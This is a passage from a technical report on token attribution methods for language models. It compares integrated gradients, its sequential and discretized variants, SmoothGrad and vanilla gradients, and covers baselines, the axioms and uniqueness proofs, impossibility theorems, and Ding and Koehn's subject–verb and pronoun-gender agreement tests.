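Symmetry, too, can fail for individual embedding numbers. Enguehard says it fails for two interchangeable words, but if the words are identical and swapping their positions never changes the output, masking either one has the same effect, so their scores are equal.

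Because the sequential method satisfies completeness for each word, masking a word and running the model again gives the same score for that word, apart from numerical error. For a sentence of 25 words, masking takes 26 forward passes, while the sequential method with 50 steps takes 1,250 gradient computations. The path affects how a word's score is divided among the numbers in its embedding, but users normally add those parts together.

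### How much the path improved the results

Sanyal and Ren tested BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on three sets of film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative. Enguehard repeated the set-up. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removal of the top-scoring 20% of words. Higher values count as better. Enguehard's results for SST2, the set of short reviews, were:

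| Method | Baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized | Padding | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Sequential | Padding | 0.466 | 0.398 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
| Discretized | Mask | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |
| Sequential | Mask | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.392 |

With padding as the baseline, the discretized path scores better than the straight line, as Sanyal and Ren had reported for eight of their nine combinations of model and dataset, but with masks the straight line scores better on this measure in all nine. Changing the baseline improved ordinary integrated gradients far more than switching to the discretized path had. The sequential method still scores best in seven of the nine combinations with masks, but often by a small margin.

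Both papers also report log-odds, the change in the predicted class's log-probability after the top words are replaced. These figures are not comparable between the padding and mask baselines. Gradient × input uses no baseline, yet its log-odds for BERT on SST2 are −0.454 in the padding results and −0.263 in the mask results, probably because the replacement token changed along with the baseline.

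Sanyal and Ren's own checks give only limited support to the idea that points near words produce better scores. Anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary gave about 90% of the log-odds improvement on IMDB reviews and 65% on Rotten Tomatoes reviews. The correlation between log-odds and distance from real words averaged 0.32 but ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and each value came from just three methods.

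Sinha Roy and Kundu's variant starts from evenly spaced points on the straight line and moves each one to a nearby word. With DistilBERT on SST2, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.389, compared with 0.248 for integrated gradients. But their variant used a mask baseline, while their figures for integrated gradients match the results Sanyal and Ren got with a padding baseline. Enguehard had already obtained 0.445 using the straight line with a mask baseline.

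Aghababaei and colleagues ran the most independent test, on tweets, film reviews and personal stories. Zero, padding and average baselines performed almost identically. The mask was slightly but consistently the worst, so its advantage did not carry over even to another model built on RoBERTa. The sequential method beat ordinary integrated gradients only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about 10 tokens, and it took ten times as long. They ran the sequential method with fewer steps on the longer texts, but this probably matters little because the number of steps hardly affected the results for ordinary integrated gradients.

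### Decoder-only and diffusion models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they predict each token from the earlier ones, and they usually have no mask token. For these models, Enguehard suggests using padding as the baseline, and Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest padding or zero.

Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the path from zero for a LLaMA-3.2 1B prediction, the word "liberal" in a sentence that mentioned Columbia. About 1% of the way along the path, the gradients were very large and concentrated on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to put much of their weight on the start of a text regardless of its content. Further along, function words such as "and" often had the largest gradients. The final scores favoured early tokens and obscured "Columbia", which the plain gradient had highlighted.

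This is one example, and expecting "Columbia" to stand out is a judgement of plausibility. The paper also tested six decoder-only models by replacing the top-scoring tokens with zero vectors and measuring the fall in the correct token's log-probability. On a passage-completion task with LLaMA-3.2 3B, integrated gradients scored 0.69 and gradient × input 1.12, where higher is better. The two were almost equal on the Qwen models. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients scored higher, at 1.34 compared with 1.17.

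*GrAInS* (2025), however, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it compared, on both language models and models that also process images. The paper uses token scores to steer a model's output.

Newer paths might avoid the region near zero. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes a method that bends the path around areas of high gradient, though it was not designed specifically for text.

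Another option is to use a model that was trained on the baseline input. Diffusion language models learn to restore masked tokens, and Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the mask as the baseline for their 8-billion-parameter diffusion model. They argue that the model has learned to treat the mask as missing information, while zero and padding baselines are unfamiliar to decoder-only models. They also say that the model was trained on the states along the path, but this is true only of the two ends, because training never blends a token with a mask.

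*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a fully masked prompt as the baseline and integrates over the vectors inside a chosen layer. Completeness here means that the token scores add up to the effect of inserting the prompt.

### Whether the metrics can identify a better path

Methods do well on the tests above when their scores predict the effect of removing words. Sequential Integrated Gradients has an advantage because its score for each word is the effect of masking that word alone. Its good results show that these effects help predict what happens when several words are removed, but not that its path follows the model's reasoning more closely.

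Removing words also disturbs the model. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, this makes it hard to tell how much of a fall in the prediction comes from losing important words and how much from the disturbance. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of replacement can erase one method's lead over another. On translation with Gemma-3 4B, integrated gradients led when they replaced tokens with zeros, but with padding the scores were 0.42 and 0.43. On passage completion with Gemma-3 1B, gradient × input led by 1.56 to 0.69 with zeros, but with padding the scores were 0.80 and 0.81.

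The metrics are also insensitive to the integral's accuracy. A test that uses only the ranking of words can't detect errors that leave the ranking unchanged. Aghababaei and colleagues got nearly identical curves with 50 and 1,000 steps, although the approximation error differed. The discretized method's log-odds hardly changed as its error rose from 2.3% to 11.0%.

These metrics can therefore show that two paths rank words differently and which ranking better predicts the effect of one kind of deletion, but they cannot show which path is more faithful. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes the same difficulty. It reports finding no empirical test that could separate a faulty explanation from a misbehaving model or from the side effects of altering the input, so it argues for integrated gradients from axioms instead.

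## What theorems establish about integrated gradients

An axiom here is a property that a scoring method should have, whatever model it explains. The case for integrated gradients uses six axioms. In the table, $A_i(F)$ is the score a method gives input $i$ when it explains the target $F$ at the input $x$ with the baseline $x'$. For a language model, each input $i$ is a single number in a token's embedding.

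| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If only one input differs from its baseline and the output changes, that input gets a non-zero score | If $x_j = x'_j$ for all $j \neq i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(F) \neq 0$ |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every possible input get the same scores | If $F(z) = G(z)$ for all $z$, then $A_i(F) = A_i(G)$ |
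| Dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero | If $\partial F / \partial x_i = 0$ everywhere, then $A_i(F) = 0$ |
| Linearity | The scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores | $A_i(aF + bG) = a\,A_i(F) + b\,A_i(G)$ |
| Completeness | The scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input | $\sum_i A_i(F) = F(x) - F(x')$ |
| Symmetry | Two inputs with interchangeable roles, equal values and equal baselines get equal scores | If swapping $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes $F$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $A_i(F) = A_j(F)$ |

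Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats two of them, sensitivity and implementation invariance, as fundamental. The vanilla gradient violates sensitivity when the output has levelled off. DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance because it replaces gradients with finite differences and combines them layer by layer, and the chain rule does not generally hold for finite differences.

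Linearity is useful for comparing two candidate words, because the scores for the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" equal the scores for "are" minus the scores for "is". Symmetry matters much less in practice, because two embedding numbers in a trained language model will almost never be exactly equal and have fully interchangeable roles.

Implementation invariance limits what the scores can reveal. Camburu and colleagues' toy program looks for rating phrases in a film review, from the highest-rated down, and stops at the first match. A second program could look up every phrase and return the highest rating it finds. The two programs give the same rating to every review, but if a review contains "nice" and "good", only the second program uses "good". Under the axiom, both programs must get the same scores, so the scores can't reflect which words each program used. The axiom is harmless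 only under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that models with the same predictions reason in the same way.

### Why completeness holds

The proof of completeness takes two steps. Let $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ be the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} F(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}$$

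Integrating both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ turns the left side into $F(x) - F(x')$ and each term on the right into the integrated gradients score of one input.

Integrated gradients therefore satisfy sensitivity. If only input $i$ differs from its baseline and the output changes, the factor $x_j - x'_j$ is zero for every other input, so all the other scores are zero. Input $i$ must then receive the entire change in output, so its score is not zero.

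The 2017 paper presents sensitivity as a consequence of completeness alone. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that the argument also needs unchanged inputs to score zero. A method that always attributed the whole change in output to the first input would be complete, but would violate sensitivity whenever a change in the second input alone changed the output.

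The proof of completeness also depends on how smooth the function is. The 2017 paper assumes only that the output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that these conditions are insufficient. Cantor's staircase meets both, but it climbs from 0 to 1 with a slope of zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions whose output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, provided the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ fails the second condition on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where it has no gradient at any point. Many current language models use smooth activation functions, which avoid this problem.

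### Cost sharing and the meaning of credit

Economists had studied the same formula decades earlier as a way to share costs. Suppose several participants commission a joint project, participant $i$ demands the amount $x_i$, and $F(x)$ is the total cost. The Aumann–Shapley method, from 1974, treats all the demands as growing from zero in the same proportion. For each extra unit of demand, a participant pays the amount that unit adds to the total cost at that point. Replacing the demands with embedding numbers and the cost with the target gives integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

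Other cost-sharing rules satisfy the same axioms but divide the total differently. Shapley–Shubik, the best-known alternative, switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages each input's effect on the output over all possible orders. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the members of a group. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes Aumann–Shapley as one of several ways to extend it to quantities that vary continuously.

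*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applies integrated gradients to the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). The output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. On the straight line between them, $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$ everywhere past the baseline, so the output depends only on $x_1$. Integrated gradients therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.

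The output stays at 0 until both $x_1$ and $x_2$ have switched, so under Shapley–Shubik the input that switches second gets the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each input one half.

Both answers are defensible. Only $x_1$ limits the output, since raising $x_2$ further would not change it, but without $x_2$ the output would be 0. The dummy axiom does not favor either answer, because it concerns only inputs that never affect the output, and $x_2$ does affect it at other input values. The 2017 paper concedes that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective".

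In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give an example that they think favours integrated gradients. The function $x_1^{100}x_2$ rises from 0 at a baseline of zero to $2^{101}$ at the input (2, 2). Shapley–Shubik splits this increase equally between the two variables, while integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101 because $x_1$ is a factor 100 times and $x_2$ only once. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive, but it is sensible if the question is what deleting an input would do, because setting either input to zero makes the output zero.

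Researchers also disagree about whether an input's score should depend on the data as well as the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that integrated gradients and Shapley values give non-zero scores to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the quantity that the model predicts. For example, a model might subtract a reading of background noise from a noisy measurement. The noise reading alone doesn't help predict the true value, but the model uses it. A non-zero score would be faithful, because faithfulness concerns the model, although it would wrongly suggest that the reading is associated with the true value.

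### The dispute over uniqueness

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) nevertheless argued that integrated gradients was a special choice. It defined a path method as one that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. It claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. The paper acknowledged that Shapley–Shubik, which averages over many paths, also satisfies all the axioms, but objected that it takes a lot of computation and may evaluate the model on combinations of feature values unlike anything in its training data.

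The claim about path methods relied on a theorem from cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks, because it assumes that costs never fall as demand grows and that nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as an input increases, so scores must be allowed to be negative. The axioms then also permit paths that double back, which the theorem had excluded.

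Such routes can give absurd scores. For $F = x_1x_2$ with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), one such route is (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1). Integrating the gradients along it gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, even though the two inputs have identical roles and increasing either one never lowers the output when both are between 0 and 1.

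Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the inputs move from their baselines towards their actual values. For smooth functions, they proved that the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods in which no input ever moves back towards its baseline. These averages include integrated gradients and Shapley–Shubik.

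The claim that only the straight-line path satisfies the symmetry axiom is also false as stated. Lerma and Lucas observed that the axiom restricts a method only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines. A method can take the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others. They constructed a method whose path straightens as the differences between the two inputs disappear. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* repeated the original claim in 2025.

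Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved that integrated gradients is unique under several other sets of axioms:

| Axioms | Methods among which integrated gradients is the only one that qualifies |
|---|---|
| Symmetry and affine scale invariance | Methods that use a single path without doubling back |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance and proportionality | All methods that use a baseline |
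| Linearity, completeness, dummy and symmetric monotonicity | All methods that use a baseline, for smooth functions |

Affine scale invariance means that changing an input's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the scores unchanged. It rules out Lerma and Lucas's construction because it forces a method to use stretched copies of the same path for every input and baseline. Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the input's value when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Under symmetric monotonicity, if the output responds at least as strongly to one input as to another everywhere between the baseline and the actual inputs, the first input's score per unit of change must be at least as large as the second's.

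These theorems are sound, but using them to choose a method requires first choosing axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality at first seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and they think a single best method is unlikely to exist. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey similarly describe choosing a method as choosing which axioms to keep.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

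*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for complete and linear methods, a positive score does not generally mean that increasing the input would raise the output, and a zero score does not generally mean that the output does not depend on the input. Users often draw both conclusions. Linearity here requires only that, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends on its own function alone. Integrated gradients meets both conditions, as does SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values.

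They treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as input $j$ increases within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. The user sees only the scores and applies some decision rule, which may involve chance. Let $p_{\text{rise}}$ be the probability of a correct answer for whichever rising model the rule handles worst, and $p_{\text{fall}}$ the same for falling models. A coin toss achieves one half on each. Always answering "rises" achieves 1 and 0. In both cases the sum is 1, and the theorem proves that no rule based on the scores can do better:

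$$p_{\text{rise}} + p_{\text{fall}} \leq 1$$

The same limit applies to any other pair of local behaviours, including "changes" and "stays constant".

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the possible models can combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour further away. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.

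The proof depends on how much freedom a model has away from the input:

1. Consider models that depend only on input $j$. Completeness and linearity then fix every score. Input $j$ gets the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, and all other inputs get zero.
2. Fix how the model behaves near the input. Its output at the baseline can still take any value, so input $j$ can receive any score.
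3. Choose a rising model and a falling model whose scores are the same. A decision rule sees no difference between them, so if it answers "rises" with probability $q$ for one, it does so for the other. It is right with probability $q$ on the rising model and $1 - q$ on the falling one, and these add up to 1.

Integrated gradients can give the same score to two functions that respond in opposite directions to a small change in the input. For example, let $f(x) = x$, and let $g$ rise with slope 4 from 0 to $x = 0.5$, where it reaches 2, and then fall with slope −2. Both functions equal 1 at $x = 1$, and with a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives both a score of 1. For $g$, the average slope is half of 4 plus half of −2, which is 1. But a small increase in the input from $x = 1$ would raise $f$ and lower $g$. The vanilla gradients, 1 and −2, show this difference. Bilodeau and colleagues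 proved that the gradient reliably shows how the output responds to a change in the input if the change is small enough.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that satisfying them does not make the scores a guide to how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey therefore misread the theorem when they describe it as proving that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

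### Experiments and repeated queries

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three sets of small images. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained each network's outputs on 20 test examples. They checked whether the scores could be used to predict which direction of change in a feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the correct answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recording the output.

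Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. The vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set all features to zero, their average after rescaling, than with one that set them to their minimum values.

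These experiments show that the problem can affect ordinary trained networks, not just contrived functions. None of the datasets contained text, so the experiments don't show how often it affects language models. Both tasks also concerned changes near the input, which favours methods that examine that region.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model. To find out whether a feature matters, a user can vary it randomly many times, run the model on each variation, and check whether the output ever changes by more than a chosen amount. This is certain to work eventually if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In their example, the output can change no faster than the inputs, and the user wants to detect a 1% change in output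 from a 5% change in ten features together. Doing so with over 90% probability takes about 20,000 runs, while their formula gives five runs for a single feature.

Randomly varying a whole embedding would therefore be infeasible, but answering questions about text rarely requires it. To learn whether a model would still predict "are" if "companies" became "company", a user can replace the word and run the model once.

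### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class, but the scores could still be informative about most of those models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that the score and the local slope have opposite signs for more than a quarter of these functions.

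The published condition for this result, that the average of the baseline's $n$-th power lies between 0.5 and 1, appears to be too weak. For $n = 2$, single baselines of −0.8 and 0.8 both meet it, but the signs disagree for about 31% of the functions with −0.8 and only about 2% with 0.8. The score reflects the local slope much more reliably when the baseline is close to the input, but the usual baselines for language models are far from real text.

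Another reply is that the theorem assumes continuous inputs, whereas text is discrete. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof works for discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, though it needs more notation. If a model's target is a sum of separate contributions from each token, the score for "Europe" is its contribution minus that of the baseline token. The contribution of "Asia" could be anything, so the score can't predict what would happen if "Asia" replaced "Europe".

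The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues refutes a common reading of the scores, but it does not show that they are miscalculated. In a model like the one in the last example, the score for "Europe" correctly gives the effect of replacing that token with the baseline token. The scores of 1 for $f$ and $g$ are also correct as comparisons with the baseline. When inputs interact, even these comparisons can be wrong, as the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ showed.

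Trained models are also not arbitrary functions, and training may favour regular ones. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how regular a model must be for an explanation to be informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of outputs at other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. If a model can be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because a tiny wiggle there can produce any slope without changing the outputs elsewhere. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help, but the gradient becomes informative if there is also a limit on how fast it can change.

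For a single input at distance $D$ from its baseline, the integrated gradients score divided by $D$ is the average slope along the path. If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, this average differs from the slope at the input by at most $\beta D / 2$. The score therefore gives the right direction whenever the average slope is larger in magnitude than $\beta D / 2$. Günther and colleagues proved a similar result for the vanilla gradient on tabular data.

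So the reply is convincing only if someone can show that the gradient changes slowly over the whole distance to the baseline. But on the one language model path that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the gradients changed sharply between the zero vector and the text. Limiting the gradient's size alone would not be enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues note that their theorem still holds under such a limit.

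### Does integrated gradients fail on flat paths?

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that integrated gradients can miss an influential input if the whole path lies in a flat region. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0). Along the path, the value inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2, so the output and all the gradients stay at zero, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ both score zero. Yet raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

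The calculation is right, but it does not show that integrated gradients fails to explain the output. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no change to divide up. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so each score must be zero. If the input is (2.1, 0) instead, the path leaves the flat region just before its end, and the scores are about 0.076 and 0.024, which add up to the output of 0.1.

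Pramanik and colleagues extend the argument to smooth functions whose gradients along the path are tiny instead of zero. The same reply from completeness applies, because if all the gradients are tiny over a path of moderate length, the output hardly changes between the path's ends. Their example does show that a zero score is no evidence about how the function behaves at distant inputs.

Their own method adds second derivatives and the effect of masking each token. Neither would help in this example, because the second derivatives at (0, 0) are also zero and resetting either input to −1 leaves the output at 0.

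## Ding and Koehn's tests on grammatical agreement

Theorems can show what saliency scores fail to guarantee, but not how often the scores mislead people about real text. To measure that, researchers need predictions for which they already have some idea of the right explanation. Grammatical agreement provides many such predictions. A present-tense English verb agrees in number with its subject, so a model that predicts "are" after "the children with the telescope" should have relied on "children" and not on "telescope". Software can find the subject, so researchers can test thousands of sentences without paying people to mark the important words.

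### Earlier tests on verbs and translations

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) introduced this kind of test in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*. They trained four small recurrent networks to process Wikipedia sentences up to the verb and predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. When a prediction was correct, they checked whether the highest-scoring word was the subject. For all predictions, they checked whether the highest-scoring word was a noun of the predicted number. If the text is "the link provided by the editor above" and the verb is "encourages", a top score for "link" meets both criteria, while a top score for "editor" meets only the one about number.

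The gradient norm ranked the subject first in only 19% to 63% of correct predictions, depending on the network, while always choosing the last word before the verb would have succeeded in about two thirds. Gradient × input reached 56% to 81%, and integrated gradients, summed into signed scores, reached 78% to 90%. Poerner and colleagues attributed the norm's poor results to its lack of a sign. They also warned that the subject is not always the only clue to the verb's number. In "few if any events in history are", for example, the word "few" also suggests a plural verb. They therefore trusted comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures.

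They did not test SmoothGrad. Its first strong results on text came from *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019), which used saliency scores to match each word of a translation with its source word. For a transformer translating German into English, gradient × input had an alignment error rate of 77.7%, worse than the 53.4% for attention weights. SmoothGrad cut the rate to 36.4%. Ding and colleagues had tuned SmoothGrad's noise on 30 sentences from this test set, but the same settings also cut the error rate for Romanian to English from 74.6% to 41.2%.

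They concluded that a transformer's gradients vary so sharply that the gradient at one point rarely represents the region around it. But the amount of noise mattered, since doubling it from 0.15 to 0.3 made the alignments in a German example almost random. They advised against using word alignment to evaluate saliency methods, because it is often ambiguous which words correspond, and suggested subject–verb agreement as a clearer task.

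### Models, sentences and settings

Ding and Koehn took up this suggestion in 2021, using full language models instead of small classifiers. They tested a 16-layer transformer with 247 million parameters and two recurrent networks, a three-layer LSTM with 162 million parameters and a four-layer QRNN with 154 million. They trained all three on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The transformer predicted text best, with a perplexity of 18, compared with 38 for the LSTM and 32 for the QRNN. A perplexity of 18 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely words.

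They built four datasets, two about the number of a verb and two about the gender of a pronoun:

| Dataset | Agreement | Text | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | Verb number | Natural sentences from the Penn Treebank | 1,448 |
| Syneval | Verb number | Sentences made from templates | 6,280 |
| CoNLL | Pronoun gender | Natural documents, with up to 512 words of context | 586 |
| Winobias | Pronoun gender | Template sentences with one man and one woman | 1,000 |

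Ding and Koehn chose difficult cases. From 49,168 Penn Treebank sentences, they kept only cases with at least one noun of the wrong number and with other words between the subject and the verb. In the CoNLL cases, the person mentioned closest to the pronoun is always of the other gender, so a method that just favours recent words would fail.

For SmoothGrad, Ding and Koehn averaged over 30 noisy copies and set the variance of the noise to 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix. The norm of an embedding matrix generally grows with vocabulary size, so the same factor could mean a different amount of noise in another model. For integrated gradients, they used 100 steps but did not report the baseline, which makes those results harder to interpret or reproduce.

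Ding and Koehn computed one score per word by taking the dot product of the gradient with the word's embedding. Their "vanilla gradient" is therefore what this report calls gradient × input, and their SmoothGrad scores also include this multiplication.

### The cue and attractor test

Ding and Koehn's plausibility test checks whether the scores favour the nouns that a person would expect. For verb number, it works as follows:

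1. Replace the model's last layer with a new layer that predicts only "singular" or "plural". Train the new layer and leave the rest of the model unchanged.
2. Run the model on the text before the verb and note which tag it predicts.
3. Sort the nouns into cues, which have the same number as the verb that actually follows, and attractors, which do not.
4. Compute saliency scores for the predicted tag.
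5. If the model predicted the expected tag, the scores pass if the highest-scoring cue beats the highest-scoring attractor. If it predicted the other tag, they pass if the highest-scoring attractor beats the highest-scoring cue.

The gender tests use "masculine" and "feminine" in the same way. A pronoun of either gender could follow a Winobias sentence, so neither tag is correct. Ding and Koehn arbitrarily treated the feminine tag as the expected one.

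In "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next word is "are", so "companies" is the cue, and "U.S." and "Europe" are attractors. Suppose the model predicts "plural" and the scores are −0.3 for "U.S.", 0.5 for "companies", 0.7 for "wanting" and 0.2 for "Europe". The scores pass because "companies" scores higher than both attractors. The score for "wanting" doesn't matter because the test compares only nouns. If the model had predicted "singular", the scores would be for that tag instead, and "U.S." or "Europe" would need a higher score than "companies" to pass.

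The new layer was added because the choice of verb depends on more than the subject's number. After "At the polling station people", a model might predict "vote". The plural form depends on "people", but the choice of "vote" over "sing" depends on "polling station". A high score for "station" would then be reasonable, but the test would count it against the method. Restricting the prediction to number avoids this problem.

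### Pass rates

The transformer's pass rates, with expected and other predictions combined, were:

| Method | PTB | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |

Chance is slightly above one half on PTB because cues are more common than attractors there. The vanilla gradient beat chance by only about 0.01, which is within one standard error for 1,448 cases, so on natural sentences its scores were no better than random numbers at choosing between cues and attractors. SmoothGrad scored highest on all four datasets. A preference for recent nouns can't explain its results, because always choosing the nearest cue or attractor would have done no better than chance on any dataset.

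The transformer predicted the expected tag in 92% of the PTB cases but only 59% of the Syneval cases, where the sentences are designed to mislead. The many errors on Syneval are a useful check because a method that always favoured the grammatically correct noun would fail whenever the model was wrong. SmoothGrad passed 92% of these cases, and integrated gradients passed 94%.

The results for the recurrent networks were less consistent. On the LSTM, integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad on PTB (0.816 to 0.780), but SmoothGrad led on the other three datasets. On the QRNN, integrated gradients led on PTB, Syneval and CoNLL. SmoothGrad passed only half of the CoNLL cases on the QRNN and did worse than the vanilla gradient, although Ding and Koehn describe both SmoothGrad and integrated gradients as consistently better than the vanilla gradient.

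The vanilla gradient on the LSTM fell well below chance, with a pass rate of 0.304 on Syneval and 0.288 on CoNLL. Random scores would have done better, so these scores contained information about the nouns, but usually with the wrong sign. Each Syneval sentence has exactly one cue and one attractor, so reversing the sign of every score would have raised the pass rate to about 0.70.

The transformer's largest advantage was on CoNLL, where the relevant name may be hundreds of words back. Because the networks predicted gender about equally well there, Ding and Koehn suspect that gradients shrink as they pass back through a recurrent network one word at a time, while attention gives a transformer's gradients a shorter path.

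### Consistency under substitution and distillation

Ding and Koehn also ran two faithfulness tests, based on Jacovi and Goldberg's prediction and model assumptions.

The substitution test relies on the prediction assumption. It swaps nouns without changing their gender or number, which should barely affect the scores. For example, "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because". The test computes the Pearson correlation between the scores before and after the swap, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. Unlike the cue and attractor test, this comparison covers every word. The test uses only the template sentences, because natural sentences are hard to alter without side effects.

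The distillation test relies on the model assumption and compares the scores from two models on the same text. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. From the 16-layer transformer, Ding and Koehn distilled a student with four layers and 61% fewer parameters. The transformer's correlations, for the expected case, were:

| Test and dataset | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
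|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, Syneval | 0.367 | 0.604 | 0.521 |
| Substitution, Winobias | 0.545 | 0.775 | 0.542 |
| Distillation, PTB | 0.160 | 0.584 | 0.239 |
| Distillation, Syneval | 0.219 | 0.598 | 0.450 |
| Distillation, CoNLL | 0.289 | 0.688 | 0.219 |
| Distillation, Winobias | 0.104 | 0.656 | 0.310 |

SmoothGrad was again the best in every row, though its correlations were moderate. A correlation of 0.6 means one set of scores accounts for only 36% of the variance in the other. On CoNLL, integrated gradients was less consistent than the vanilla gradient in the distillation test, although it passed far more of the plausibility cases.

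Plausibility and consistency results diverged more sharply for the recurrent networks. For the LSTM on Syneval, SmoothGrad had a higher plausibility pass rate than integrated gradients (0.950 compared with 0.888) but a lower correlation in the substitution test of consistency (0.481 compared with 0.736).

A method can do well on the cue and attractor test even if its scores change when nouns are replaced, because the test ignores most of the words. Ding and Koehn give an example from the QRNN, using the sentence "The grandmother examined the grandson for injuries because". SmoothGrad ranked "grandmother" above "grandson" for the feminine tag, as expected, but the scores of the other words changed when "sister" and "groom" replaced the two nouns. The vanilla gradient's scores stayed much the same after a substitution but ranked the two nouns wrongly. Ding and Koehn conclude that scores are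 trustworthy only if they do well on both kinds of test.

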